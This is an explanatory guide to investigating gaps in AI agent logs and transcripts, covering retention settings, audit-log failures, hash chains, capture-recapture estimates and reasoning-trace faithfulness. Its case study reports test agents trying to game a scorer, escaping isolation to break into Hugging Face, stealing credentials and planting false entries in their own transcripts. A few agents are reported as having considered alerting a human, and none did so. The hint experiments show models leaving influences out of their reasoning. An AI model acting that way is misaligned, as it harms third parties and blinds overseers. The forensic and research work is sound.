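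North Carolina's version, in UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]*, requires that the organisation regularly made *and preserved* such records. A log wiped every week would fail that condition for anything older than a week.

In a prosecution for stealing a rental car, for example, a witness could testify that the company's computer showed no rental for the car at the time, according to *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records*. A party probably also has to show that the record would regularly include the missing detail. Indiana University gives the example of a record that doesn't mention a second person in the room. Similarly, if a harness records every command the model requests, an entry missing from the agent's transcript could help prove that the model never requested a deletion. It would not help rule out deletion by a script the model ran, because the harness doesn't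 regularly record what happens inside scripts.

Rule 803(7) governs only whether a jury may hear the evidence, and the jury then decides how much weight to give it. The rule also rarely appears in published decisions. UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* describes a search for North Carolina criminal appeals that cite it or the equivalent rule for public records. The search found none, although the post's author remembers using both rules in practice. Appeals are a poor record of what lawyers do at trial, so the lack of citations was weak evidence that nobody uses the rules.

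### What the system was configured to keep

An investigation of an agent usually depends on at least two retention settings, one at the model provider and one on the machine that runs the harness. The table below gives the main defaults in late 2026. They come from OpenAI's and Google Cloud's data guides, Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *Covered Models*, and Google's *Abuse monitoring*. "Zero retention" means the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering a request.

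| Where the records are | Kept by default | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and responses in abuse-monitoring logs, up to 30 days; data from the Responses API, 30 days | Zero retention for customers that OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic API, most models | No prompts or responses | Up to two years for sessions that safety systems flag |
| Anthropic API, Claude Fable and Mythos from version 5 | Prompts and responses, at least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for some eligible customers |
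| Google's Gemini API | Prompts, context and responses, 55 days | Separate settings for the logs that customers can see |
| Google Cloud, most Google models | Only prompts that automated checks find suspicious, up to 90 days | No such logging for customers with a Master Agreement |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models such as Claude Fable and GPT Astra | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Zero retention for some approved projects |
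| Claude Code's files on a user's machine | Transcripts, 30 days | Users can change the period or turn transcripts off |

A provider's pages sometimes conflict on how long it keeps data. According to Anthropic's platform guide, the company doesn't keep conversation content by default, but a June 2026 Anthropic policy page states that it deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. An investigator who needs a prompt from last week should ask Anthropic about the account involved rather than conclude from either page that the prompt is gone.

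The defaults also change quickly. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company softened the rule less than three months later, after discussions with more than 100 business customers. Investigators need the terms that applied on the day of the incident, which may differ from those now on the provider's website.

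A provider may still hold records from a customer who says it has zero retention. An OpenAI customer with zero retention can still use the Conversations API, which stores data until somebody deletes it. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for a particular model, with written notice. Anthropic keeps transcripts from its Managed Agents service until the customer deletes them, unless the customer hosts the service itself.

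Sometimes the use of a model shows that retention was on. In June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, required customers to agree to data retention and sharing before they could use certain models. If billing records show that one of those models ran, copies of its prompts should have existed somewhere for a time.

A record can also survive after the copy on the user's machine is deleted. Claude Code deletes local transcripts after 30 days, but Anthropic's Compliance API for business customers can keep copies of these local sessions for six years by default, unless the customer has zero retention for those sessions. Anthropic also documents an environment variable that users can set to stop Claude Code from writing transcripts at all. An investigator should check for that setting before treating a missing transcript as suspicious.

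### What the system writes in practice

Even the right settings don't guarantee a record. SANS's *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), a guide for security analysts, describes five places where logging can fail in Microsoft 365. If one subscription lapses, activity from Teams and Copilot silently stops reaching security teams' tools, even though the main audit log is on and they often assume this means everything works. One table that analysts commonly use contains about 40% of the activity in the audit log by default, and nothing in the data shows that the rest is missing.

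The most direct check is a control test, in which someone performs a known action, notes the time, and searches the log for it. The test should use the same software version, settings, type of account and route as the disputed action, and the same search that failed to find the disputed entry. For example, if the agent may have deleted files through a script, the test should delete a file through a script, not with an ordinary command.

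Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, found a serious fault in Microsoft's audit log by accident. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Korman was trying to trigger the log on 4 July 2025 to test a product. When a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log normally showed that Copilot had opened it for that user, but sometimes this record was missing. Korman found that asking Copilot not to link to the file was enough to cause the omission, for any file. A departing employee could have used this to read confidential documents without leaving a record, but a user who simply didn't want a link would have left the same gap.

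Korman calls the resulting log "empty", but other accounts are more specific. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Copilot produced an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) explains that the audit event existed but lacked the file's name. An investigator who listed a user's Copilot activity would therefore have seen an event, but one who searched for the file's name would have found nothing and might have concluded that nobody had used Copilot to read the file.

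Korman reported the fault on the day he found it, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. Microsoft scheduled a full fix for 17 August and told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers. Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem about a year earlier. So for any incident before 18 August 2025, a missing file name in a Copilot record is weak evidence that Copilot didn't open the file. Nobody has published how often the omission happened, but Korman ran into it by accident, which suggests that it wasn't rare.

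After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros ran another control test by asking Copilot to find and summarise a document without linking to or citing it. This time the audit record listed the files. That result supports relying on the log from then on, but it can't show what the log captured in June. An investigator who tests a system months after an incident has to find out whether anyone has updated it since.

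One successful test is also weak evidence that a log is reliable. If a log misses 5% of a certain kind of action, 20 tests in a row will all succeed about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Ruling out a miss rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 successes in a row. After 20, the miss rate could still be as high as 14%, so a missing entry might divide the odds of the event by only about 7, rather than the 20 that a 5% miss rate would give. These figures hold only if the misses are independent. If logging fails for whole days at a time, 59 successful tests on one day are little evidence that it will work the next.

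A record may also seem to be missing because the search failed to find it. In *It's not always what you find…*, the forensic examiner Sam Raincock adds that an examiner may find the data but not know how to interpret it. Raincock recommends that examiners list the searches they ran and say that those searches found nothing, rather than say that the device contains nothing. For an agent investigation, such a report might list the log files searched, the dates they cover, the search terms, and the result of the control test.

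### How records disappear without anyone hiding them

The most common innocent cause of missing records is probably expiry. In 2026, Claude Code users filed a series of complaints on GitHub about missing conversations. dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing* traces the losses to the default 30-day retention period. The program permanently deletes old transcripts when it starts. Opening Claude Code to look for an old session can therefore delete it, so an investigator should copy the transcript folder first.

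Expiry by age is a good explanation if every transcript older than 30 days is gone and every newer one remains. It isn't a good explanation for a missing ten-day-old transcript when others from the same week survive, unless someone had set a shorter retention period on that session's machine or turned transcripts off. Old transcripts that survive don't rule out expiry, because Anthropic's documentation lists several exceptions. For example, Claude Code pauses the clean-up when it can't read the retention setting, and recent versions keep desktop app sessions at any age.

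*Truncation* removes part of a record and keeps the rest. Korman wanted to publish a screenshot of the Copilot omission happening by chance, but Copilot had shortened the chat history, so the relevant part was no longer visible. Software may also cut long command outputs to a fixed length before saving them. An investigator can look for other records that stop at the same length, which would suggest an automatic limit.

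*Container resets* were one reason activity was missing from the Hugging Face transcripts. OpenAI deletes the data in its hosted containers when they expire, while Anthropic may keep container data for up to 30 days. The transcript may still show that the agent ran a program, even though the program and the files it produced are gone.

*Context compaction* is more specific to AI agents. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long run approaches the limit, software replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. A harness that appends each new event to a file keeps the original text, but one that saves only the current context overwrites it. The provider may have no copy either. OpenAI retains no data from compaction on its servers when the customer has turned storage off. A related feature, context editing, clears old tool results and reasoning from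 what the model reads.

After compaction, an agent may write that it finds no sign of having run a command. This may accurately describe its remaining context, but it is weak evidence that the command never ran. Investigators should search the earliest stored version of the transcript and treat the compaction summary as a separate, less complete record.

*Sampling* means keeping only some records on purpose. Under one of OpenAI's privacy arrangements, the company may retain flagged content and a sample of other requests. If a system keeps a random 1% of requests, the absence of a request from its records is almost no evidence that nobody made it. For most of its own models, Google Cloud instead selects which prompts to log based on whether automated checks find them suspicious. A prompt may be missing from those logs because nobody sent it, the checks didn't flag it, or the customer's contract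 exempted it.

### OpenAI's missing audit entries

A *faulty migration* can remove records for months while the rest of a system works normally. In November 2025, OpenAI split a large internal service into smaller ones. According to OpenAI's incident report, one of the new services lacked the correct environment variable, a setting that told it where to send entries for customers' audit logs. The service kept processing requests but dropped the audit entries.

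OpenAI's alerts should have caught the failure, but a second, unrelated fault in the same part of the system had disrupted monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert at the time for a drop in the number of audit entries. The loss continued until customers reported it. OpenAI opened an incident at 16:47 Pacific time on 19 February 2026, found the missing setting, and deployed a fix at 19:04.

The fault affected 18 types of event, including creating and deleting API keys, inviting and removing users, and changing projects and rate limits. An investigator would want these entries after the theft of an API key. OpenAI's list of affected types does not include others, such as logins, so a customer's log could have looked active throughout. Any customer who ran a control test by creating a key and looking for its log entry would have quickly discovered the fault.

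Recovery was only partial. On 20 February, OpenAI asked Microsoft's Azure cloud service for detailed histories of its databases, but Azure didn't have them, and OpenAI's own systems for copying database changes hadn't stored the full history either. Two days later, OpenAI began rebuilding entries from the data it had. For six types of update, it could restore only the latest change to each item, so a key that someone altered three times would show one alteration.

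OpenAI could not restore the actor details for any of the affected events. Those details would have shown which user or API key made a change, and from what network address and browser. A rebuilt log might show that somebody deleted a key in January 2026 but not who did it. For these event types between November and 19 February, a missing actor doesn't suggest tampering, because OpenAI's repair left the actor out of every restored entry. In any other period, it might.

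OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in each event type and is adding actor details to its databases as a second source. It advised customers to check their own identity and change-management records for the affected period.

In a comparable failure, a bug in Microsoft's internal monitoring software stopped some log data from uploading between 2 and 19 September 2024. This left gaps in customers' security logs for services such as Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which helps detect attacks. Microsoft told customers that the bug was unrelated to any security breach. Because only some data was lost, a customer who ran one control test during those weeks might have found its log entry and wrongly concluded that logging was working.

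### Signs of a fault and signs of deletion

OpenAI's failure looked like a fault because it removed whole types of event, began with a migration, and affected many customers. An investigator shouldn't count these signs as fully independent evidence, because a broken shared service will usually both remove whole types of event and affect many customers.

The files left on a machine can help show why a transcript is missing. Claude Code gives some sessions a scratchpad, a folder for temporary files. Its automatic clean-up deletes the scratchpad along with the transcript, but `claude purge`, which a person can run to delete a project's transcripts, leaves the scratchpad in place. A scratchpad without a transcript therefore suggests that somebody deleted the transcript deliberately, possibly for a good reason, since Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted and can contain passwords. A missing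 scratchpad is only weak evidence of automatic clean-up, because an operating system may clear temporary folders when it restarts.

A fault doesn't rule out concealment. An employee who knew about the software fault behind the Copilot omission could have used it to read files without the files' names appearing in the log. The signs below help explain why a record is missing, but investigators need other evidence to decide what happened during the gap.

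| Sign | More likely with a fault | More likely with targeted deletion | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A whole event type, machine or period is missing | Only entries about the disputed event are missing | A fault can affect one rare type of event, and a careful person may delete a whole day to hide one minute |
| Timing | The loss starts with an update, migration, restart or expiry date | The loss starts just after a complaint, or covers exactly the disputed minutes | Systems change so often that most gaps begin near some update, and people also tidy up innocently after a complaint |
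| Other customers | Others lost the same kind of record at the same time | Only one customer is affected | A customer's own settings can cause a local fault, and providers may not notice or announce a wider one |
| Traces of a delete command | Error logs show failed writes, with no delete command | Command history or a system log shows someone deleting the file | Automatic clean-up also deletes files, and someone who removes a log can remove the trace too |
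| Copies elsewhere | No copy ever received the entry | A backup or outside service still has it | A failed transfer or a shorter retention period can also leave a record in one place and not another |

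## Detecting gaps and estimating how much is missing

A log can lose entries and still look normal, as OpenAI's audit logs did for months. Investigators can find many such losses by checking features built into the log or by comparing the log with another record. With two records, they can sometimes also estimate how much is missing.

### Features that make a gap visible

The simplest safeguard is a sequence number. If a harness numbers every entry and the log runs 1041, 1042, 1044, then entry 1043 is missing. This works only if the software assigns the number before the step that might fail. If it assigns the number while writing the entry to disk, an event that never reaches the disk leaves no gap. Some software skips numbers harmlessly, for example when a database reserves a number for a change that it then cancels. An investigator should check whether the same software skips numbers in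 normal use.

Sequence numbers don't reveal entries missing from the end of a log. A log that stops at 1042 looks the same whether that was the last event or somebody deleted everything after it. Stating the total in advance solves this problem. In the Hugging Face incident, agents sent each other files in numbered pieces, and some labels gave the total number of pieces. Wijk and colleagues rebuilt 4,489 files and found clear evidence of another 1,366 that were incomplete or corrupted. Where a label gave a total, it nearly always matched the number of pieces they found. In some of the exceptions, the sender seemed to have stopped partway and never created the missing pieces.

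A heartbeat is an entry that software writes at fixed intervals, whether or not anything else has happened. It helps distinguish a quiet system from a broken log. If a heartbeat is due every 60 seconds and the last one is from 14:05:00, something failed before 14:06:00. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident built a system like this to find out when their containers reset. It posted regular updates for other agents, and when the updates stopped early on 12 July, the others could tell when the reset happened.

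A heartbeat is evidence only about the path it travels. In OpenAI's audit-log failure, one service stopped sending entries while others continued, so heartbeats from the others would have continued too.

An alert on falling volume, which OpenAI lacked at the time, compares the number of entries with the usual number. It can work faster for more common events. Suppose a company's staff create about 100 API keys a day, at random times. Fewer than 60 in a day would be extremely unlikely by chance, so an alert at that level would catch a serious loss of entries within a day and almost never go off by mistake. If they create only two keys a day on average, a day with none happens by chance about 13.5% of the time. For an event that happens once a week on average, more than four and a half weeks must pass with no entries before the probability of such a gap happening by chance falls below 1%.

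Volume alerts also won't catch the removal of a single entry, which may be all somebody needs to hide one action. A fall in volume may have nothing to do with logging. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents in two batches stopped at about the same time, even though the batches had started at different times, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain can reveal the removal of even one entry. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a piece of data. If the data changes, the code almost certainly changes too, and with a good hash nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same code. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry's own text together with the previous entry's hash. Here is an invented example, with four-character codes in place of the much longer ones that real systems use:

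| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01 read settings file | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02 delete backup | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | 14:03 send report | b94a | 21f0 |

Suppose someone deletes entry 2. Entry 3 still lists b94a as the previous hash, but the entry before it is now entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e. A program that checks the chain will report an error at entry 3. The person could change the previous hash in entry 3 to 7c1e, but then entry 3 would no longer produce its own recorded hash, 21f0. They would have to recompute that hash and then the hash of every later entry.

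Anyone who controls the whole log can do this in moments, so a hash chain is much stronger if the system regularly sends its latest hash to someone else. A customer who holds a copy of 21f0 will notice that the altered log ends with a different hash. The outside copy also helps if someone deletes entry 3, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

A broken chain doesn't show what the missing entry contained or whether a person or a disk fault removed it. An investigator still has to look for the signs of faults and deletion described earlier.

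### A second record kept by someone else

Comparing a log with someone else's records can expose losses that the log's own features don't reveal. It can also connect two investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to an attack. OpenAI's server name and the same storage account had also come up in Hugging Face's investigation. OpenAI describes these matches as evidence that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

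Hugging Face also had to combine records to reconstruct the intrusion. While stopping it, the company retrieved some of the agents' logs from a server that belonged to neither company. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that it recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and compared them with its own platform logs. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, and Hugging Face deciphered most of it. The count includes only recovered actions, so the true number may be higher.

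These records contained the agents' actions but not their full reasoning, which affected the conclusions drawn from them. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the reasoning traces, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They had an AI agent classify the main motives of 100 of the agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It classified about 60% as trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and the two motives often overlapped.

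The second record can be something other than a log, such as a database's internal catalogue. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes how the blogging software company investigated why its production database was suddenly empty. The company searched the application's logs for a mass deletion and found nothing. But the catalogue showed that the main tables were newly created and that hardly any rows had been deleted from them, so something had removed and rebuilt the tables rather than emptying them. A table listing past changes to the database's structure was also gone, which pointed to one particular development tool.

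Wisp then searched nearly 2,000 Claude Code session files for that tool's destructive commands. One file contained a command, run at 14:32:39, that had mistakenly used the live database as scratch space. The first new user account in the empty database was created at 14:33:51, 72 seconds later.

Wisp treats this match as confirmation of the timeline. But the new account shows only that the wipe happened by 14:33:51, so on its own it would fit many earlier commands equally well. The case is strong mainly because the command also explains the state of the tables. The deletion never went through the application, so its absence from the application's logs is to be expected.

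Comparing records by time also requires reliable times. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times in the Hugging Face transcripts from moments when an agent saw the time, for example after asking its computer for the date. They tested the method about 139,000 times by hiding a known time and estimating it from nearby known times. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the known times came in clusters, so the test hardly covered stretches with few of them, and the largest error was about nine hours. An action that seems to fall inside a gap may therefore have happened before or after it.

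### Events that nobody recorded

None of these methods can reveal an event that left no record anywhere. Suppose an agent runs a script that opens a confidential file, and neither the harness nor the operating system logs file reads. The sequence numbers will be continuous, the hash chain will be valid, and the heartbeats will arrive on time. The log will look the same as if the script had never opened the file. A second record will help only if opening the file left a trace in it.

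A control test can still show that a system doesn't record file reads. The test won't recover the lost event, but it keeps the investigator from treating a log that looks complete as evidence that the script didn't open the file.

### Estimating a total from two records

Comparing two incomplete records can sometimes give an estimate of the total number of events, including those missing from both. The method, called capture-recapture, is best known as a way of counting animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. The proportion of marked fish in the second batch is an estimate of the proportion in the whole population.

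Suppose a harness log contains 400 of an agent's requests to a cloud service, the service's own log contains 300, and 240 requests appear in both. The harness log has 240 of the service's 300 entries, or 80%, so it probably captured about 80% of all the requests. If 400 is 80% of the total, the total is 500:

total = first count × second count ÷ overlap = 400 × 300 ÷ 240 = 500

Together the logs contain 460 different requests (400 + 300 − 240), so about 40 are missing from both.

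The formula assumes that the two records are independent, meaning that a request missing from the harness log is as likely as any other to appear in the service's log. A shared failure breaks this assumption. Suppose the agent made 1,000 requests, but 200 of them came during a fault that stopped both logs. Of the other 800, the harness log captured 640 and the service's log 480, with 384 in both. The formula then gives 640 × 480 ÷ 384 = 800, which leaves out all 200 requests made during the fault.

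The estimate can also be too high. If one log contains mostly file operations and the other mostly network requests, few entries will match, and the formula will give far too large a total. Failing to recognise matches also inflates the estimate. In the first example, overlooking 24 of the 240 matches would raise the estimated total from 500 to 556, and the number missing from both logs from 40 to 72.

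A small overlap also makes the estimate unstable. With counts of 30 and 20, an overlap of three gives an estimated total of 200, and an overlap of four gives 150.

Logs from a single agent run often share a computer, a network and a clean-up schedule, so they are likely to fail together. If records are matched reliably across the logs, it is therefore usually safest to treat the estimate of how many are missing as a minimum.

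### The Hugging Face incident

The best public example of measuring completeness comes from the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can exploit software flaws. It intended to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. About 1,200 agents began communicating through an improvised message board on an internal server and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many looked for ways to cheat the scorer, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its production systems and took credentials and some private data. Hugging Face's *Security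 incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Tracing messages back to transcripts

Wijk and colleagues had two records of the agents' activity, the message board with the agents' posts and the transcripts that should have contained the actions that made those posts. If they picked messages at random and looked for the matching actions in the transcripts, the share they found would be an estimate of how complete the transcripts were. This is the same step as finding that the harness log has 240 of the cloud service's 300 entries.

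They sampled ordinary messages and left out files. About 87% of the 1.2 million entries in their copy of the board were pieces of files, and a single file could take up thousands of entries, so a random sample of all entries would mostly have tested file transfers.

The investigators first worked at OpenAI's offices at the end of July. They received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day, so their first draft could say only that they were unsure how complete the data were. They asked for a broader set of transcripts, but OpenAI said assembling it would take substantial extra time. OpenAI chose to have them continue with the existing transcripts and describe the limits.

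On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators drew 100 random messages. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and they found the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. That is 20%, but a sample this small is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 48%.

OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly for the same 15 messages and found six of them. The data hadn't changed, so the first search had found at most half of the matches. Anyone reporting a completeness figure therefore needs to know how good the search was as well as how large the sample was.

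OpenAI also repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 random messages, kept about 300 that were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face, and traced 25% of them to agents in the set. Because the search had probably missed some matches, OpenAI estimated coverage at roughly 30%. With 300 messages, the sampling error on the 25% is about five percentage points either way.

The investigators had therefore seen less than a third of the relevant activity. Because their set was chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, it was not a random sample and would tend to overrepresent agents whose transcripts contained those signs. The investigators warned in their 7 August draft that they could be missing important events. After confirming the low coverage, OpenAI invited them back to work with a more complete set.

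### The final set

For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board's address. This produced 1,196 transcripts, or about 1,300 with those from the earlier set. The investigators drew a new random sample of 100 messages from the same dates. They then had an AI agent search every transcript for the action that wrote each message, and try other approaches if the first search failed. The results were:

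| What the search found | Messages |
|---|---|
| The exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| A likely writer, but the transcript ended before the message appeared | 3 |
| The writer, but a container reset had wiped that part of the transcript | 2 |
| A likely writer, but no matching action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| No writer | 1 |

Wijk and colleagues' published version of this table adds up to 101, probably because it includes a message from a background script twice. The table above includes that message once, among the three that appeared after a transcript ended.

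Those three messages appeared about 30 minutes, two hours and three and a half hours after the last recorded activity of the agents that probably wrote them. The latest came from the background script, which an agent had started much earlier. Because the script was still running, the agent probably was too, which would mean the end of its transcript is missing. But the script may have kept running after the agent finished, in which case the transcript is complete.

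Both messages missing from transcripts because of resets came from the same agent. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and wiped the recent part of its transcript, but its messages stayed on the board. This agent's later reasoning mentioned messages that it had apparently written but did not remember sending.

For 99 of the 100 messages, the investigators found at least a likely writer among their transcripts, so the transcripts left out few of the agents that used the board. But they found the exact action for only 93, because some of the transcripts were incomplete. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts capture "a bit over 90%" of it.

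A different random sample would have given slightly different numbers. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples. For 93 out of 100, the interval is roughly 86% to 97%. For 99 out of 100, it starts at about 94.6%, so the sample alone doesn't quite justify "well over 95%". The board held more than 60,000 messages of this kind, so an interval of 86% to 97% means that between 1,800 and 8,400 of them may have no matching action in the transcripts. The investigators would have needed a sample of about 625 messages to narrow the uncertainty around 93% to two percentage points either way.

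The interval doesn't account for matching errors. If the AI agent had wrongly matched three messages, the correct figure would be 90%. This is a concern because the investigators found such agents unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Wijk and colleagues separately estimated the losses from container resets. They assumed that the resets whose length they couldn't estimate fairly confidently had lasted about as long as those they could. This suggested that resets had wiped 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. The investigators considered that too high, for reasons that OpenAI redacted, and settled on 3% to 4%. In the message sample, resets accounted for two out of 100, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%. The two methods are consistent,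 but the sample is too small to strongly confirm the estimate.

The 93% also applies only to activity that left a message on the main board. OpenAI selected the final transcripts by searching for the board's address, so both records could be missing an agent that joined the attack without using the board, just as both missed the 200 requests lost in the shared fault. The agents also communicated in other places. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same server, and the investigators' scans of transcripts suggest that only a small minority went elsewhere. But those transcripts might not include an agent that used only other channels.

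Hugging Face's 17,600 recovered actions could be a better test, because they come from records that don't depend on the message board. We could estimate how much of the attack itself OpenAI's transcripts captured by trying to trace a random sample of these actions to the transcripts.

The figure also cannot be applied to other dates. Agents had used an earlier message board in May and June. OpenAI cleared that board as a side effect of rebuilding the server after an outage on 4 July, though the company had preserved the old server's storage. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* notes that the outside investigators examined only a small part of the episode.

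### What changed with nearly complete data

In early August, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been. With the final set, they could see which agents had written and read particular messages, so they could group the messages by project and work out the order of events. They could then describe large joint projects in which some agents assigned work to others.

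The investigators also learned on the third visit that they had misunderstood the word "PHASEONE", which appeared repeatedly in the messages. They had taken it for a stage in one of these projects, but it was an agent's name, and it usually referred to a leading coordinator that had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. They had made this mistake because they hadn't seen enough of the surrounding transcripts.

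The investigators didn't discover until their third visit that some agents had put false entries in their own transcripts. The extra data helped, but they had also followed up on an earlier automated search for deception, which had missed the false entries, and added a search specifically for tampering.

Finding nothing is also more informative when the records are more complete. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human to what was happening, and only three to six that considered it. Suppose an alert from one agent would appear only in that agent's transcript. Transcripts covering 30% of the activity would miss such an alert 70% of the time, so finding nothing would divide the odds that it was sent by only about 1.4. With 93% coverage, finding nothing would divide them by about 14.

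Those numbers are based on the assumptions that the missing activity is no more likely than the rest to contain an alert, and that the search would find any alert in the data. If the search found only 80% of alerts, the 14 would fall to about 4. Recovering every missing transcript would then raise the 4 only to 5, so the investigators would learn more by improving the search than by asking OpenAI for the remaining data.

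## Missing steps in a model's written reasoning

Wijk and colleagues counted three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but they could include only agents whose reasoning traces mentioned the idea. If another agent considered it without writing about it, its transcript would look the same as one from an agent that never considered it, so the count is a minimum. The more often the models write down what affects their actions, the closer the count is to the true number.

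A harness writes a log entry because its code runs every time a tool call passes through it, but no such mechanism produces a reasoning trace. The model writes the trace the same way it writes its answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The trace contains only these tokens, not the large calculation inside the model that produced each one. Training encourages models to write reasoning that leads to good answers, but nothing forces the text to include every cause of an answer. A trace can therefore contain every word the model wrote and still lack the step an investigator is looking for. Researchers call a trace "faithful" if it reflects what produced the answer.

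Investigators can test a trace much as they would test a log, by introducing a known influence and checking whether it appears in the trace.

### The hint experiment

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the usual version of this test on 12 reasoning models from nine developers. It has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and save its answer and trace.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option. Young used six kinds of hint, including a Stanford professor's supposed opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer, and an answer key that somebody had supposedly accessed without permission.
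3. Keep only the cases in which the model's answer changed to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The third step matters because a hint that had no effect doesn't belong in an account of how the model reached its answer. The answer changed to the hinted option in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a hint. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the trace as acknowledging the hint in 7,161 of those cases, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge the hint more often.

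Earlier results were worse. Young reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models with patterns in the position of the correct answers, or with answers attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their written explanations never mentioned the bias. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) introduced the six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for a higher score, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

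### What an omission is worth

If a trace never acknowledges a hint that had no influence, the likelihood ratio for a missing acknowledgement is 1 minus the acknowledgement rate. For a model that acknowledges a hint's influence 25% of the time, a missing acknowledgement multiplies the odds that the hint had influence by 0.75. An investigator who started at even odds would still put the probability of influence at 43%. With an acknowledgement rate of 95%, the multiplier is 0.05, the same as for a missing entry in a log that captures 95% of tool calls.

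The table applies the same calculation to some of Young's measurements:

| Model and hint | Traces that acknowledge it | Multiplier if a trace doesn't | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash, its supposed earlier answer | 13.9% | 0.86 | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a professor's opinion | 24.2% | 0.76 | 43% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash, five kinds of hint | 39.7% | 0.60 | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, five kinds of hint | 89.9% | 0.10 | 9% |
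| Qwen3.5-27B, the automated grader's expected answer | 96.4% | 0.04 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, unauthorised access | 98.1% | 0.02 | 2% |

Qwen3.5-27B appears twice because its two rates are so different. If its trace doesn't mention the grader's expected answer, the model very likely didn't use it, but an investigator learns very little from a trace that doesn't mention a professor's opinion. Across all 12 models, the acknowledgement rate was highest for unauthorised access (79.4%) and lowest for the model's supposed earlier answer (35.5%). A model's overall rate can therefore mislead an investigator who is interested in one kind of influence.

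The calculation also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on it and counted 53.9% of traces. Young's other method first searched for phrases such as "professor said", accepted any match, and counted 97.3%. A missing acknowledgement divides the odds by about 2 using Sonnet 4's count, while a missing mention seems to divide them by 37 using the other count.

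The figure of 37 is too high, because a model can mention a professor's opinion and then reject it. Suppose traces mention the professor in 97.3% of cases where the opinion changed the answer and in 90% (an invented figure) of cases where it didn't. The chance of no mention is then 2.7% in the first case and 10% in the second, so a missing mention divides the odds that the opinion changed the answer by about 3.7.

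If a model mentions hints more often when it rejects them than when it follows them, then leaving a hint out is some evidence, though weak, that the model followed it. Studies seldom report how often models mention the hints they reject, because the third step of the experiment discards cases in which the answer stayed the same. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* examined cases in which models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue. These cases made up 67% to 76% of the total, and many models failed to mention the cue in them too.

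### Why the measurements disagree

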